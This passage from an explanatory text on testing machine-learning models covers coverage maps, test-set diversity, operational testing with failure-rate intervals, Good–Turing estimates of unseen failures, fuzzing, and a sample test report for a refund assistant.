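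In an example that represented each image with two numbers and divided each number's range into ten sections, 45 handwritten digits reached 34 of the 100 cells. The network can turn a point in an empty cell back into an image. For one empty cell, it produced a zero that looked different from the zeros already in the test set. A tester can then look for more digits like it, but can't tell from an uncovered neuron what kind of input to look for.

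For the main experiments, Byun used seven numbers, each divided into five or six sections. This gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells, so the planned 10,000 tests could cover at most 13% or 4% of them. On handwritten digits, 7% to 8% of the tests chosen with the map exposed an error, compared with 11% or 12% of randomly chosen tests. On small photos, the map made almost no difference. It helped most with a network that steers a car, where 31% to 65% of its tests exposed an error, compared with 16% to 17% for random choice. The candidate images for that task came from different conditions than the training images.

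Ranking candidates by signals from the tested network, such as its uncertainty, found more errors than the map did on all nine networks. It also made the test sets less balanced, but combining it with the map restored some of the balance.

A learned map can only represent differences that were present in its training images. If none of those images showed snow, the map still assigns an image of a snowy road to some cell, and the team may already count that cell as covered. Other cells may stay empty because no real image belongs in them.

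### Diversity of the test set

A team can avoid dividing the inputs into cells by measuring how different its tests are from one another. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared this approach with neuron-based coverage. They used VGG-16, an existing image network, to turn each image into a list of features. If the rows of $V$ are these lists, the geometric diversity of a test set $S$ is

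$$G(S) = \det(V V^\top)$$

This score is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the images' feature lists, drawn as arrows. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Two similar images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score 0.01, and two identical images score 0.

Many wrong answers can have the same cause, so the researchers counted faults instead of errors. They grouped misclassified images by their features and by their true and predicted labels, and treated each group as one fault. This gave 85 to 187 faults for each of six combinations of network and dataset. To check the grouping, they retrained two of the networks on most of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks classified 67% to 69% of that group's remaining images correctly, but only 28% to 30% of the images in other groups.

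They then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether sets with higher scores exposed more faults:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 of 30 |
| Seven coverage criteria together | 18 of 210 |

Chance alone would produce about five of the 18. Diversity did much better, although its correlations were mostly only about 0.3. The comparison may also favour diversity, because the same VGG-16 features define both the diversity score and the groups that count as faults. A varied test set might therefore reach more groups whatever the network gets wrong. Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for this effect in two of the six combinations and didn't find it, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. They studied only image classifiers. In their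 preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the raw number of errors.

When two test sets are the same size, it is reasonable to prefer the one with the higher diversity score. But the score doesn't show whether a set is diverse enough, and a set chosen for variety contains too many unusual inputs to show how often the model fails in normal use.

### Testing on what users send

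Operational testing draws inputs at random from actual use, to estimate how often users will see a failure. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that correctness for a neural network should itself be a probability. If $D$ is the distribution of inputs in use, the requirement is

$$P_{x \sim D}(\text{the network fails on } x) \le \varepsilon$$

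This requirement allows some inputs to fail, so a team doesn't need a proof that covers every input. The team can instead draw 1,000 requests from its logs and count the failures. If 28 fail, the estimated failure rate is 2.8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.9% to 4.0%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and a biased oracle can cause a larger error. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero tested a digit classifier on 20,000 images without using their labels. The true success rate was about 96%. An oracle based on the majority vote of three networks gave an estimate of 98.6%, which was too high because the networks sometimes made the same mistake. A set of automatic rules gave 92.3%, because the rules rejected some correct answers. With 20,000 images, the sampling error is only about 0.3 points either way, far smaller than the error in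 either estimate.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies operational testing to language models by simulating use before release. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, it forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. At a factor of five, a forecast of one in 10,000 could correspond to an actual rate anywhere from one in 50,000 to one in 2,000. The simulation was still better than a set of prompts that had previously caused problems at predicting which misbehaviours would become more or less common.

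### When the failure rate no longer applies

A model's overall failure rate can change when its use changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of English requests and 10% of Greek ones. If a tenth of the requests are Greek, the overall failure rate is 1.9%. If the shop expands in Greece and the Greek share rises to 40%, the rate becomes 4.6%. A team that knows the new shares can reweight its old results, but only for the kinds of request it has tested.

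**Tests can miss failures that are rare but costly.** If one request in 100,000 causes a loss of a million euros, the average loss is 10 euros per request, but 1,000 tests have only a 1% chance of including such a request. Safety targets can be far stricter. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million driving hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving.

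An attacker searches for failures rather than drawing requests from the shop's logs. Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer, for example, easily found disagreements between two classifiers that agreed on every ordinary test image. A low failure rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence of how long an attacker would need to find a failure.

### Estimating what has not been seen

Even if use stays the same, the next request could fail in a way the team has never seen. The usual estimate of that probability comes from wartime codebreaking. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

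Suppose each test shows one kind of behaviour, and kind $j$ has probability $p_j$. The next test shows kind $j$ for the first time if the first $n$ tests all miss it and the next one doesn't. Adding this up over all kinds gives the average chance of something new:

$$m_n = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n$$

Now count the kinds that appear exactly once in $n+1$ tests, and call this number $f_1$. The single appearance of kind $j$ can be in any of the $n+1$ tests, so

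$$\mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_j (n+1)\,p_j(1-p_j)^n = (n+1)\,m_n$$

Dividing by $n+1$ gives $m_n$. *Forking* (2026) also uses this identity to study how often a text continues in a new way. In practice, testers divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests run. If 1,000 tests show 30 kinds of behaviour exactly once, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 30/1,000, or 3%. If six of the 30 are failures, the chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is about 0.6%.

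This estimate needs an interval too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 16 points either way, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0% to 19%. A simpler way to get a narrow interval is to fix the list of known kinds and run a second round of testing on 1,000 fresh requests. If 30 of them show a kind that isn't on the list, the Wilson interval is about 2% to 4%.

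Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a limit that a team can check after every test. It uses the same betting idea as the sequential tests of a pass rate. A bettor bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least $u$, and each test multiplies the money by

$$1 + \lambda(u - Z)$$

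where $Z$ is 1 if the test shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $u = 3\%$ and $\lambda = 1$, it takes 102 tests in a row without a new kind of failure to multiply the money by 20. Early in testing, when most failures are new, such a bettor would lose nearly everything. The method therefore divides the money among bettors who start at different times and bet different amounts. Stopping is safe because the chance of something new can only fall as the list of known failures grows.

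One experiment used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. Random sampling took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A second approach used a cheap automatic judge, with random checks against trusted labels. It took only 896 trusted labels, but it needed 8,943 sessions because the method has to allow for the judge's mistakes.

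### From codebreaking to fuzzing

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing by comparing a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested the image library libjpeg-turbo, and each path through the program counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. At that rate, AFL would need about 15 minutes to find the next new path.

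AFL had found no crashes, and any crash would have counted as a new species. The estimated chance that the next input reveals a new species is therefore also an estimated upper limit on the chance that it crashes the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this the residual risk.

Estimating how many species remain unseen is harder than estimating the chance of finding a new one. Böhme uses a formula from ecology that adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of species found, where $f_1$ is the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours of fuzzing, this gave a total of about 6,370 paths, and after 24 hours about 5,200. After a week, fuzzing had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was much too high and the 24-hour estimate too low.

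### What the estimate requires

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it keeps changing where it searches. In experiments on six programs, the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. But they apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, not to the files users will open.

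Related prompts also break the assumption. Suppose a team writes ten rewordings of every prompt, and an unusual prompt causes the same strange behaviour all ten times. That kind of behaviour no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimate can be close to zero even though the next unusual prompt would show something new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the estimate to text from language models, warns that shuffling grouped samples doesn't make them independent. A better estimate is the number of kinds that appear in only one group, divided by the number of groups.

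The team must also agree on how to sort behaviours into kinds. If every different wording counts as a kind, 1,000 long answers may all be unique, which gives an estimate of 100%. If the only kinds are "pass" and "fail" and both occur more than once, the estimate is zero. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't have prevented it. The team should choose its rule before seeing the results.

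### No dataset covers an open world

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that no image dataset can show that a model is safe in an open environment. A camera could take at least $10^{400}$ different pictures, so nobody can list them all and draw a random sample. Researchers instead collect images from the internet or with their own cameras until each category is full. An image's chance of being included can then depend on how easy it is to classify, for example because people take more photos in good light.

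The main difficulty is that the test images aren't a random sample of the possible images, and collecting more in the same way doesn't fix this. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. The number of possible images matters much less, because a random sample of 1,000 is about as accurate for a population of $10^{400}$ as for one of a million.

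They also derive an upper limit on the error of a non-random sample, and it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. They conclude that measured performance is probably far from the truth. The limit alone doesn't support this, because it describes the worst case. Better evidence comes from experiments they cite, in which image classifiers did much worse on new test sets collected by the same procedure as the originals.

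Some organizations can record every input their model receives. A hospital can test a model on all the X-rays it took in a year and apply the result to the next year, if its patients and machines don't change much. A company that logs its users' requests can't claim that its model works on every request, but it can report how often one checkpoint failed on a random sample of last month's requests and estimate how likely a similar request is to show a new kind of failure.

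### A model test report

A report for the refund assistant could look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object tested | One checkpoint, identified by its checksum, with version 14 of the instructions and the shop's filters. Other checkpoints from the same recipe are not included. |
| Conditions | Temperature 0.7, recorded seeds, batch-invariant server, fixed software and GPU type |
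| Sample | 1,000 requests drawn at random from the February logs, one per customer, each run once |
| Oracle | Two people judged every answer and discussed disagreements |
| Overall pass rate | 972 of 1,000, or 97.2% (95% interval 96.0% to 98.1%) |
| Pass rate on Greek requests | 54 of 60, or 90% (80% to 95%) |
| Inputs covered | All 720 pairs of values of the ten listed conditions, using 30 written requests run ten times each. Their results do not count towards the pass rates above. |
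| Estimated remainder | 6 kinds of failure seen exactly once, so about a 0.6% chance that the next request shows a new kind. In 500 fresh requests, 2 did, or 0.4% (0.1% to 1.4%). |
| Not tested | Deliberate attacks, languages absent from the logs, and failures too rare to appear in 1,500 requests |

If the shop gets 100,000 similar requests a month, the interval for the fresh requests works out to about 100 to 1,400 failures a month of kinds that weren't on the team's list. The shop can use that range to decide how many people it needs to check refunds after the release.
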